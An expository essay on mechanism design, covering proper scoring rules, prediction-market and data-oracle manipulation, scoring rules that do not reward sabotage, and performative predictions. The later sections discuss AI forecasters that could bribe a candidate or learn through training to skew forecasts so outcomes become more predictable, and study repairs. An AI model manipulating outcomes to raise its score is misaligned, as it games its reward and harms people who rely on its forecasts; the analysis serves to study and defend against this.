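# When agents can change the outcome, the evidence or the score that a mechanism relies on

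## What honest-reporting mechanisms assume about actions and outcomes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. For example, an auctioneer does not know what each bidder would pay, and an insurer does not know which of its customers are ill. Both have to ask, and the people they ask may gain by lying. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines payments or decisions based on agents' reports or actions and an observed outcome. The principal is the person or organization that runs the mechanism and wants the information or a good decision.

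The economist Leonid Hurwicz started the field of mechanism design in 1960. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes his version, in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every possible combination of messages. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each agent's best choice among the actions the designer modelled.

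Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example of a mechanism that fails this test. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between. A seller whose true value is $0 can report it honestly and sell at $10 or $50 with equal chance, for an expected $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only to a buyer who values the object at $100, but at a price of $90, so he expects $45 and lies. Myerson's repair applies when just one side reports being keen to trade, meaning a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100. The sale then goes through only five times in six, at a price that gives the keen side a gain of $20. Honesty and lying now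 both bring the $0 seller an expected $33.33, so he has no reason to lie. However, there is a 1/12 chance that two people who could both have gained do not trade.

The seller in this example can only report $0 or $80. These two reports make up his modelled action space, the set of actions the designer's proof assumes an agent can take. Myerson points out that the result fails if the seller can also look at the buyer's report before making his own. If he learned that the buyer was keen, he would expect about $67 from lying and $50 from honesty.

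Economists looking for the best mechanism can consider only honest ones, because of a theorem called the revelation principle. For any set of rules, and any equilibrium in which agents lie and disobey as suits them, some incentive-compatible mechanism produces the same result. The proof uses an imaginary, trustworthy mediator who collects everyone's true information in confidence, works out the lies each agent would have told under the old rules, applies the old rules to those lies, and tells each agent to do what he would have ended up doing anyway. An agent gains nothing by deceiving this mediator, who is already carrying out the agent's best strategy. Allan Gibbard proved an early version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it. The principle depends on the trustworthy mediator, and it can fail where the mechanism also relies on evidence that agents can falsify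 at a cost.

### Paying for a forecast

When the report is a probability, the usual mechanism is a scoring rule, a formula that pays the forecaster according to the forecast and what then happened. Under the obvious formula, an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the principal pays an amount equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever occurred. This rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70% chance expects to receive 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, but 0.70 if she reports 100%.

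A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster who cannot affect the event expects most by stating true beliefs. It is strictly proper if only true beliefs achieve this. The standard example is the quadratic or Brier score,

S = 1 − (x − p)²

where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. (Some authors leave out the 1, or flip the sign and call the result a loss. The incentives are the same.) Let q be the true probability, which the forecaster knows and cannot change. Her expected score is

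q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²]

= 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term contains her report, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. The rain forecaster now expects 0.79 if she reports 70% and 0.70 if she reports 100%.

If she reports honestly, her expected score is 1 − q(1 − q). This equals 0.75 when q is 0.5, 0.91 when q is 0.9, and 1 when the event is certain or impossible. The curve is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. *U-Calibration* (2023) states the same result for losses, where the honest forecaster's expected penalty is the concave curve q(1 − q).

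This is no quirk of the quadratic formula. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if the honest forecaster's expected score G(q) is a strictly convex function of the true probability and the payments follow its tangents. One direction is easy to see. Fix a report, and the expected score is a straight line in q, since it is just an average of two payments with weights q and 1 − q. The honest forecaster always sits on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a bundle of straight lines is convex. In the other direction, a designer can start from any strictly convex G with slope G′ and read off the payments:

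if the event occurs, G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

if it does not, G(p) − pG′(p)

Put in G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and the Brier score comes out.

Every strictly proper scoring rule therefore gives forecasters who can influence an event, rather than only observe it, a motive to do so. An honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's probability, so it is highest when the event is either certain or impossible. Under the Brier score, both extremes give the same maximum. Some designers have added fines to scoring rules to counter the motive to interfere.

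In one of the founding papers on scoring rules, published in 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy explicitly assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), which quotes this line and supplies the bracketed word, observes that most later work makes the same assumption. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) makes the same observation about earlier work, and lets the forecaster be a person or an AI system. Developers already use a strictly proper rule to train AI systems, since the loss for large language models is the negative of another such rule, the logarithmic score.

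McCarthy's forecaster was a weatherman, which helps explain why the assumption looked harmless. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the paper also aimed to get the weatherman, who can run experiments at his own expense, to run exactly the ones the principal would choose if the principal were paying. The solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business and making a fair side bet with him on the weather, at the odds that held before any experiment. The weatherman therefore needs a stake about as large as the principal's own to make a full effort. A stake that large would also give him a strong reason to change the weather or tamper with the rain gauge if he could.

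### Prediction markets and data oracles

A prediction market collects probabilities from many people at once by letting them trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event occurs. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens by a set date and nothing otherwise, a "No" contract does the reverse, and people commonly read a "Yes" price of $0.60 as a 60% chance. This reading depends on how traders behave. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to make ten cents on each contract bought at 60 cents, so she buys, which moves the price towards 70 cents. The reading works best where many people trade. Trading on exchanges registered with the US regulator came to more than $25 billion in 2025, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection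 with the Special Rule*. Like the weatherman, the trader reasons as if she cannot affect the event.

Before a market pays out, someone has to establish whether the event occurred. On an ordinary exchange, the operator does this. But some markets run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep consistent by each repeating every calculation and comparing results. These programs can't look up the weather or a share price on a website. As *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, the computers would make the request at different times, might get different answers, and could then no longer agree. An outside service, called a data oracle, therefore has to write the fact onto the ledger.

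The blockchain guarantees that the program will pay out correctly on whatever number the data oracle delivers, but not that the number is true. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) divides oracle failures into technical ones, such as bugs, tampering and poor programming in good faith, and social ones, where the people who run the service have interests of their own. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* puts the losses of blockchain finance programs in 2022 at over $400 million, across 41 attacks that manipulated data oracles.

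### Four points of attack

A designer usually assumes that the agent cannot change four things on which the payment can depend: the event, the record of it, the judgement or score that someone derives from the record, and the decision that someone makes using the forecast.

Outcome manipulation means changing the event itself to get paid for it. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that in March 2026 staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the US, warned that contracts carry a heightened risk of manipulation when they settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee's call.

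Record manipulation changes the data used to establish what happened, without changing the event itself. For example, a trader who has bet on the day's high temperature in Paris may be able to warm the thermometer. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a digital counterpart, in which attackers corrupt the sources that supply a blockchain's data without attacking the blockchain itself.

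Adjudication manipulation changes how people or programs judge or score the recorded facts. For example, the data oracle UMA settles disputes by a vote of its token holders, so anyone who acquires more than half the tokens can decide what counts as having happened.

An agent can influence the decision without tampering with anything. If the principal scores an adviser only on the project that goes ahead, the adviser can understate the prospects of the project whose results are harder to predict. If the principal then rejects that project, nobody will find out what it would have returned.

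### When manipulation pays

Hurwicz thought his field had paid too little attention to these issues. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) calls the moves that the rules allow legal strategies, and calls everything an agent can actually do, legal or not, the "true strategy domain". A proof of equilibrium shows that no player gains by switching from one legal strategy to another. Hurwicz denied that this makes equilibria self-enforcing, as some economists conclude, because the argument depends on players being unwilling or unable to cheat, and on some machinery existing to produce the outcomes the rules specify. Without enforcement, an illegal strategy may be the most profitable one. He counted enforcement as successful only if illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones in the true game, where agents can choose either.

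For a mechanism that pays for reports, this comes down to one comparison. Manipulation pays when

gain in payment + outside stake > cost of manipulating + expected penalty

The outside stake is what the agent gains elsewhere if the result changes, and the expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the punishment. A proof of incentive compatibility compares honest and dishonest reports while holding the event, the record and the scoring fixed, so it doesn't show whether the outside stake is larger than the expected penalty.

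The principal may see little of what determines whether a forecaster profits from manipulating an outcome. Suppose he pays her $100 times her Brier score for predicting an event that has even odds. Honesty earns her an expected $75. For $200 she can make the event certain, with a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 fine. She would then forecast 100% and collect the full $100, but this $25 gain is less than the expected cost of $700, so she leaves the event alone. If she also holds 2,000 prediction market contracts on the event, bought at 50 cents each, making it certain is worth another $1,000 to her, and manipulation becomes profitable. The principal may know nothing about the contracts. He can also make manipulation profitable himself by raising her pay. If he multiplies it by a hundred so that she will take more care, her gain from the score alone becomes $2,500, well above the $700 cost.

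UMA's documentation says that anyone can corrupt a blockchain data oracle at some price, and UMA designs its system to keep the cost of corruption above the profit from it. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) calls this cost the price of truth. The cost is the right quantity to watch, but the profit it is compared with has to include every bet that anyone has placed on the answer, on any platform. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies penalties instead. Its forecaster can shift the true probability with her forecast, but she faces an audit that becomes more likely the further her report is from the truth. In both classes of model the paper considers, strictly proper scoring rules still fail to make honesty her best choice, but a simple class of other scoring rules succeeds.

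Not everyone who could profit from cheating does it. Hurwicz allowed for people who would never consider an illegal move, and hoped that societies could find enough of them to serve as judges. McCarthy suspected that society often works better than the theory predicts because people like to do what others expect of them. For example, a contractor does not usually botch the last job before retirement just because his reputation no longer matters. A principal who knows the agents can rely on this restraint to some extent. It offers much less protection in a market open to anyone, where one trader who is able and willing to cheat is enough to cause harm.

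## A forecaster who can cause the event being forecast

Suppose an agency pays a forecaster to estimate the probability of an attack on a power station, using a Brier score scaled so that a perfect forecast earns $1,000. She believes the chance is 10%. She also works at the station and could make the attack certain by leaving a gate open. If she reports 10% and keeps the gate shut, she expects 1,000 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = $910. If she opens it and reports 100%, she collects $1,000. She therefore profits from the sabotage if it costs her less than $90, including the risk of punishment.

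The Brier score has the same maximum at 0% and 100%, so she could also earn $1,000 by preventing the attack and reporting 0%, and she will do whichever is easier. If she raised the chance of an attack from 10% to 50%, her expected pay would drop to $750, and she gains only if she can push it above 90%. Lowering it from 10% to 9% earns her about $8 more. When an attack is unlikely, a forecaster with a little influence therefore has a mild reason to help the agency, and the danger comes from one with almost complete control, who could gain by causing the attack.

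### Scoring rules that never reward a worse outcome

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) begin *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* with two examples. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives agents no incentive to take actions that are bad for the principal, and they characterize all the principal-aligned proper scoring rules. Under this definition, agents may still have an incentive to influence the outcome in ways that don't harm the principal. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of an employee who works harder to bring a software release forward, which the principal welcomes.

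For a yes-or-no event, let G(q) again be the honest forecaster's expected score, with q now the probability of an attack. Suppose she can raise that probability to q′ at no cost. She would then report q′ and expect a score of G(q′), so she gains from raising the probability whenever G(q′) is greater than G(q). To remove this incentive for every starting probability and every possible increase, a scoring rule must have a G that never rises as an attack becomes more likely. The Brier score fails this condition because its G falls until the probability of an attack reaches 50% and then rises, returning to its starting value when an attack is certain.

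The repair is to subtract a fixed fine of 1, or $1,000 on the agency's scale, if the attack occurs. The payments become

if the attack occurs, −(1 − p)²

if it does not, 1 − p²

The fine is the same whatever she reported, so she can't reduce it by lying, and her best report is still q. Her expected score is now

1 − q(1 − q) − q = (1 − q)²

which falls all the way from 1 to 0 as the attack becomes likelier.

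| What the forecaster does, starting from a 10% chance | Brier score | Brier score with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 10% and leaves the event alone | $910 expected | $810 expected |
| Causes the attack and reports 100% | $1,000 | $0 |
| Prevents the attack and reports 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The order in which she reports and acts doesn't matter. For any report p, an attack leaves her 2(1 − p) worse off than no attack, so she gains nothing by reporting first and opening the gate later.

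A smaller fine would have stopped this forecaster. To deter someone who believes the chance of an attack is q from making it certain, the fine must be at least q times $1,000, which is $100 at 10% and $990 at 99%. But the agency is asking because it doesn't know the probability, and only the full $1,000 is enough for every belief.

An honest forecaster who said 10% still owes the agency $810 if someone else carries out the attack. The agency could avoid collecting debts by adding a flat $1,000 to every payment, but her expected pay would then be $1,810, compared with $910 without the fine. The fine may also be too small to offset an outside stake, such as a bribe from the attackers worth more than the $810 in expected pay that sabotage would cost her.

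### Why the fine costs more with many forecasters

Shi and colleagues prove that with n agents, any principal-aligned mechanism requires the principal, in the worst case, to pay on the order of n times as much as under a mechanism without this property.

The market scoring rule, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, helps to explain the gap. Each forecaster in turn replaces the current forecast with her own, and is later paid her score minus her predecessor's. The principal's total payment is therefore the last forecast's score minus the starting forecast's, because the scores in between cancel. If the Brier version starts at 50%, the principal pays at most $250 in total, however many people take part.

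Adding the fine to this market has no effect. The rule subtracts the predecessor's score from each forecaster's score, and both include the fine, so it cancels. Anyone who has raised the forecast therefore still gains if the attack happens. To keep the fine in force, the principal has to score each forecaster separately, and each must be willing to take part even if she thinks the attack is certain. Her expected pay in that case cannot be negative, and an aligned rule can't pay her less if she thinks the attack is less likely. If 100 forecasters all say 10% and nothing happens, the Brier score with the fine pays them $99,000 in total, while the market would have paid $240 for the same forecast.

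The two sums provide equally strong incentives by the measure in Shi and colleagues' erratum, which is how much a forecaster can lose by sending the same dummy report whatever she believes. Under either scheme, the safest dummy report is 50%, which can cost her up to $250 compared with reporting honestly. The principal can't save money by paying one forecaster picked at random, because each would then have only 1/n of the incentive.

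The paper extends the model to uncertainty about the principal's utility and to limits on what agents can do, and finds a similar overpayment result. In the yes-or-no case, uncertainty can make alignment impossible. Suppose a firm might turn out to prefer either a prompt launch or a delay, and it has to fix the payments before anyone knows which. The expected score for an honest forecast must then be the same at every probability of a prompt launch, which no strictly proper rule allows. Limits on actions make alignment easier. If the chance of an attack stays below 50% whatever the forecaster does, the Brier score is already aligned, because the expected score for an honest forecast only falls as the probability rises over that range.

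*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, reaches a related conclusion about experts who recommend what a firm should do. Under the paper's conditions, no expert may profit from the project's failure, which rules out betting against the firm's shares. An ordinary prediction market cannot meet this requirement, because every contract has two sides and one of them wins if the attack happens.

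### Betting on an attack

The Policy Analysis Market, which the press called "terrorism futures", was a plan by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for trading on political events in the Middle East. Congress had it shut down in 2003 because members worried that a market on attacks would give terrorists an added incentive to carry them out (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019, *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*).

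The worry is sound in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on how much a trader could win. The forecaster at the power station could gain at most $90. A trader who buys "Yes" contracts at 10 cents makes 90 cents on each one if the attack happens, and can keep buying as long as others will sell. In a small market this would hardly pay for an attack, and heavy buying would push up the price and might warn the authorities. In a large market the trader could win more and attract less notice.

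Contracts also reward partial influence, which the Brier score did not at 10%. With $1,000, a trader can buy 10,000 contracts at 10 cents. Raising the chance of the event from 10% to 30% then adds $2,000 to the expected payout. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) models traders who can pay for an action that makes a favourable outcome more likely, and who use leverage to hold a larger position than their own capital would buy. With a position five times as large, the same action adds $10,000 to the expected payout and costs no more to carry out.

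### When the traders decide the outcome together

Several traders can also share control of the outcome, as in an experiment where students traded on the ratings that students would give their instructors. Chakraborty and Das (2014) model this kind of market in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*. Two people, Alice and Bob, each hold a private opinion and later cast a vote of 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Alice trades first, starting from a price of 0.50. Bob may trade after her, and if he does not, he votes honestly.

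In the quadratic version of the market, on the $1,000 scale, Alice raises the price to 0.75. This commits her to voting 1, since she now profits from a high average. Bob sees this and can vote either way. If he also votes 1, the contract pays 1, and he earns $62.50 by moving the price from 0.75 to 1. If he votes 0, the contract pays 0.50, and he earns the same amount by moving the price down to 0.50. If Alice had raised the price any higher, he would have earned more by voting 0. She therefore stops at 0.75, he votes 1 too, and she makes $187.50. Together they make $250, the most that the market can lose.

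Neither student needs to consult their own opinion of the instructor to do this, and they don't have to speak to each other. The final price is still perfectly accurate. A principal who compared the market's closing prices with the results would find no errors, even though the ratings no longer reflected what these students thought of the teaching.

The other type of equilibrium occurs when Bob is unlikely to trade. Alice then has to predict his honest vote, and she sets the price at her true expectation of the average. If her opinion is informative about his, an observer can infer her private belief from that price. Chakraborty and Das's fuller treatment, *Trading On A Rigged Game*, describes this as manipulators running the risk of having their cover blown.

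The market avoids collusion only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that his honest vote would be 1, the quadratic market becomes collusive once his chance of trading exceeds about 4.6%. With a logarithmic rule, the threshold is 17% in one of the paper's examples and 4% in another. Adding voters who never trade reduces the problem somewhat, because Bob's vote can then reveal his opinion even when Alice's price does not.

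Votes in this model are free, which favours manipulation. Di and colleagues instead consider two employees who choose each week whether to work hard on a project while betting on whether it will finish on time. They prove that if hard work brings a net loss or net gain within a certain range, both employees report honestly and work exactly as they would have without the market. If working hard and not working hard are both free, both results can fail. The proof offers managers some reassurance, but it assumes that the employer notices and rewards effort at once, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that real employers may take longer.

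### Five words on an earnings call

On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words someone would say during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the total bet at $84,000.

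The terms of such contracts made this easy. In Accrue's *What will Coinbase say during their next earnings call?* (2025), a word counted if anyone said it during the call, in any context, so reading out a list of words was enough. Fortune (2025) treated the episode as a joke that had set off chatter among cryptocurrency users, under the heading "Is market manipulation funny?" It is still a clear case of outcome manipulation, because the recording was genuine and the contract's wording left little to argue about, but one man settled the bets by speaking for a few seconds. It makes no difference to the people who lost whether he had money on the result.

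### When traders cannot affect the event

The usual reply is that most traders can't affect most events, which is true of a large election. If one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, a trader with $10,000 riding on it gains an expected one cent by switching their vote. Di and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown voters changing their votes to win bets. Chakraborty and Das expect weak incentives wherever each person has only a small effect on the outcome.

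The reply holds when the outcome depends on many people or on nature, when no single trader can easily change it, and when positions are small compared with the cost of trying. It is much weaker for a vote in Congress, a football match or a software release. Staffers, referees and engineers often have an advantage in forecasting these events because they take part in them, and they are also the people a principal would most like to hear from.

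One way to keep a forecaster from causing the event it forecasts is to limit what it can do. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* concerns AI systems that compete to forecast best. In a comment thread on the paper, a reader asked whether one of these systems might bribe the leading candidate to drop out of an election and then bet on the rival. The reply was that a system able to act in the world would have a reason to do this, but that a predictive model can by default only make predictions. Developers remove this protection if they give the model tools. Even without tools, a model may change events by announcing its predictions.

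Another option is to limit the size of bets. This reduces the reward for interfering, but as Di and colleagues point out, a trader who reaches the limit may be unable to move the price all the way to what she believes.

### Rules on contracts and on traders

Regulators can restrict which contracts exist or who trades them. In the US, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can prohibit event contracts that it judges contrary to the public interest, including those on terrorism, assassination and war, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. In June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* proposed rule changes that, according to the Congressional Research Service, cover the types of contract that registered markets can list. Banning a contract on an attack removes the incentive it gives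 traders to carry out the attack, but also removes any information its price might have provided. Such a ban doesn't stop a staffer from trading on a vote in Congress if that contract remains legal.

The CFTC has turned to insider-trading law to regulate the traders themselves. De Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, reports that the agency now claims authority over prediction markets under Rule 180.1, which it finalized in 2011 and modeled on a securities rule. De Silva argues that the rule is inadequate for this purpose. Insider-trading law is also an awkward fit here because it mainly concerns the misuse of information, while the power station forecaster's advantage is that she can open the gate.

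Chakraborty and Das's model gives some support to a direct ban on trading by people who control the outcome, because prices in the model become informative once the other person who decides the result is very unlikely to trade. But a ban would lose the trades of the best-informed people, and someone would have to decide how much influence counts as control. It would also be hard to enforce where a friend can place the bet. A trading ban alone would not have stopped Armstrong, who needed no position in the market to read out five words, but a contract that excluded words recited from a list might have.

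## Forecasts that change the outcome by being announced

A performative prediction is one that, once announced, changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, if a newspaper reports that a run on a local bank is likely, depositors who read the forecast withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may cause the bank to fail. This can happen even if the forecast comes from a prediction-only AI (called an "oracle AI" in the literature), which people use only to answer questions or make forecasts, because depositors act on what they read. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the subject, gives the examples of stock forecasts that sway traders and climate forecasts that inform policy.

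Let f(p) be the true probability of a run once the newspaper has announced p. If nobody read the newspaper, f would be a constant. Suppose instead that

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p

so that every 10 points added to the forecast add 2.5 points to the true chance. An honest forecast is now one that is still right after publication, which means f(p) = p. Such a value is called a fixed point, and here the only one is 40%.

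Oesterheld and colleagues ask what happens if the forecaster knows f and reports whatever maximises the expected score. Under the Brier score, the expected score in this example is

0.7 + 0.35p − 0.5p²

which peaks at 35%. The newspaper prints 35%, the true chance becomes 38.75%, and the forecast is wrong by 3.75 points. Compared with an honest 40%, the report loses about 0.0014 through inaccuracy. But it also moves the true chance away from 50%, and the more predictable event is worth about 0.0027 more.

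### How far the best report strays from the truth

The same trade-off appears under every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. Let G again be the honest forecaster's expected score, with slope G′ and curvature G″. If the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′ measures how strongly the forecast moves the event, G′ measures how much the score improves as the event becomes more likely, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalizes a misreport. For the Brier score, the right side reduces to f′(p) × (p − 0.5). In the example, this is 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.5), or −3.75 percentage points.

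The error disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there, as it is at 50% under the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability of either condition holding is zero. Leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the best report is therefore almost never honest.

Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't help, because for each one there is some f whose only fixed point is not the best report. If every announcement came exactly true, every forecast would be honest, and since G is strictly convex, some forecast would have a higher expected score than 40%. A very slight weakening of the influence can make 40% the only honest forecast while barely changing the other forecast's expected score, which therefore stays higher.

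The size of the error does have a limit, which is

L_f × L_G / γ

Here L_f is the steepest slope of f, L_G the steepest slope of G, and γ the smallest curvature of G. For the Brier score with two outcomes, L_G is 1 and γ is 2, so the error is at most half of L_f. In the example this bound is 12.5 percentage points, well above the actual error of 3.75, but other cases reach it. If f(p) = 0.625 + 0.25p, the honest forecast is about 83%, but the best report is 100%. The true chance is then 87.5%, an error of 12.5 points. The logarithmic score has a smaller maximum error, about 0.22 × L_f, and under it a report of 0% or 100% is never best for an uncertain event.

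For a yes-or-no event, a designer who knows L_f can make the error as small as desired by choosing a G whose slope grows exponentially, which makes G′/G″ the same small constant everywhere. To keep the error below one point when L_f is 0.25, the designer can use a slope of e^(25p). But the penalty for a small misreport is then about 270,000 times as large at 75% as at 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and that an AI model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

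Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the newspaper assigns probabilities to no run, a run that ends in a rescue, and a run that ends in collapse. Many different forecasts now have the same value of G, so the forecaster can switch between them without changing the score an honest report would receive. If one of these switches also makes the outcome more predictable, the forecaster scores better by misreporting. For any given amount of influence, no proper scoring rule can keep the error below some minimum in every case.

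Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear versions of f, and 948 of the runs finished. The straight-line distance between the best report and the true distribution, each treated as a list of probabilities, was 0.10 on average. Errors above 5–10% were common. The location of the fixed point affected the errors somewhat more than the strength of the influence did. Errors were larger when the honest forecast was far from giving every outcome the same chance. These simulations are toy worlds, so they are evidence that the errors need not be negligible, but they are of little use for estimating how large the errors would be for a real newspaper.

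### A bank run with three honest forecasts

Influence can also create several honest forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example,

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove right if the newspaper printed them. The table compares them with two dishonest forecasts.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
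|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.922 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

A system that maximised its expected score would report 100%. It would announce that a run was certain and so make one almost certain, although it could have announced 10% and been right. Limiting it to honest forecasts would only partly help. It would never pick 60%, because G is convex and the lowest or highest honest forecast therefore always scores best. But 10% and 90% score the same, so it would have no reason to prefer 10%.

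The fine that deterred the power station employee also helps here. If the rule subtracts 1 whenever a run happens, the best announcement falls to about 2% and the true chance of a run falls to about 8%. The bank is much safer, but depositors who trust the newspaper now believe the risk is a quarter of its actual size.

### Whether training rewards influence

These results assume a forecaster that knows exactly how its forecasts affect the outcome and maximises its score accordingly. Training may not produce such a forecaster. A language model first learns by predicting existing text, which its predictions cannot change.

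Even training on live outcomes does not necessarily reward a model for influencing them. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast and then adjusts the model to fit what happened. If each adjustment treats the outcome as independent of the forecast, the model gets no credit for having caused it. In the first example, repeated retraining moves a forecast of 35% to 38.75%, then 39.7%, then 39.9%, approaching the honest forecast of 40%.

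A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that this one brought about. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Training towards stability is therefore itself a repair, and it works for any number of outcomes if the forecast's influence is weak enough for retraining to converge. It doesn't control which fixed point the model reaches. In the bank example with three honest forecasts, a model that starts by forecasting a 55% chance of a run ends up at 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends up at 90%, which is as bad for the depositors as if someone had chosen that outcome.

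Fairly small changes to the training bring the incentive back. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of policy gradients, a standard reinforcement learning method in which the developer samples different forecasts and reinforces those that score well. A forecast then gets credit for the outcome it caused, so training moves the model towards forecasting 35% instead of 40%. Learning to estimate the score of each possible forecast, and then choosing the forecast with the highest estimate, has the same effect. A search over training settings can also have this effect if it keeps whichever version of the model gets the highest total score. A model may also generalise unexpectedly and, once in use, pursue an objective that its training never directly rewarded.

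Such training would respond to the incentive faster when the forecasts have more influence. In the first example, reporting 35% instead of 40% gains 0.00125 per forecast, while chance moves the score on a single outcome by 0.2 or more. Someone comparing average scores would need roughly 80,000 forecasts of each kind to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. In the bank example with three fixed points, announcing 100% instead of 10% gains 0.036, and a few hundred forecasts of each kind would be enough. The objection is therefore fairly strong for forecasts that few people act on, and much weaker for a system whose announcements can tip a market.

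Experiments provide some evidence that models can learn to influence outcomes through their forecasts and then unlearn it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports tests in a toy environment that rewarded influence. Models did not learn this behaviour when they were scored on their own accuracy minus a competitor's, because making the outcome more predictable raises both accuracies and the gain cancels. In models that had already learned it, this scoring removed the behaviour faster and more completely than taking away the reward for influence did. A developer who finds the problem late may therefore need to do more than correct the original training.

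### A flat fee and an audit

If the score tempts the forecaster, the principal could stop paying by score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, by Alan Chan, reaches this conclusion from a model that includes the first example here. In that example, the chance of a run is 40% before any announcement, and the announcement moves it a quarter of the way towards the forecast. The expected fine from an audit grows with the square of the gap between the report and the original 40%.

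Adding the audit to the Brier score reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The best report rises from 35% to 39% if the expected fine is twice the squared gap, and to 39.8% if it is twelve times the squared gap. No finite multiple brings it to 40%, because a very small misreport adds almost nothing to the expected fine but still makes the event a little more predictable. If a flat fee replaces the Brier score, only the fine depends on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting 40%.

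The auditor has to detect how far the report is from the original probability, and an auditor who can do that hardly needs a forecaster. An auditor might instead subpoena a financial institution's documents and compare its published figure with what its staff believed. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. A flat fee also gives the forecaster no reason to find out the probability.

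The flat fee and the audit can also reward a forecast that becomes inaccurate once it is published. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the event's probability back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win. If the candidate starts with a 90% chance of winning, announcing 90% lowers it to 64.4%. The forecaster still does best by reporting 90%, because the fee and the audit reward stating the chance as it stood before the announcement.

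### Questions about a world where nobody reads the answer

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that a principal could ask an AI system what would happen if nobody read its answer. The principal seals a random selection of the answers, waits for the outcomes, and scores the system only on the sealed answers. A sealed forecast cannot start a bank run, so an ordinary proper scoring rule again rewards honest forecasts. The system gets no score for answers that people read, so it has no reason to use them to influence the outcome.

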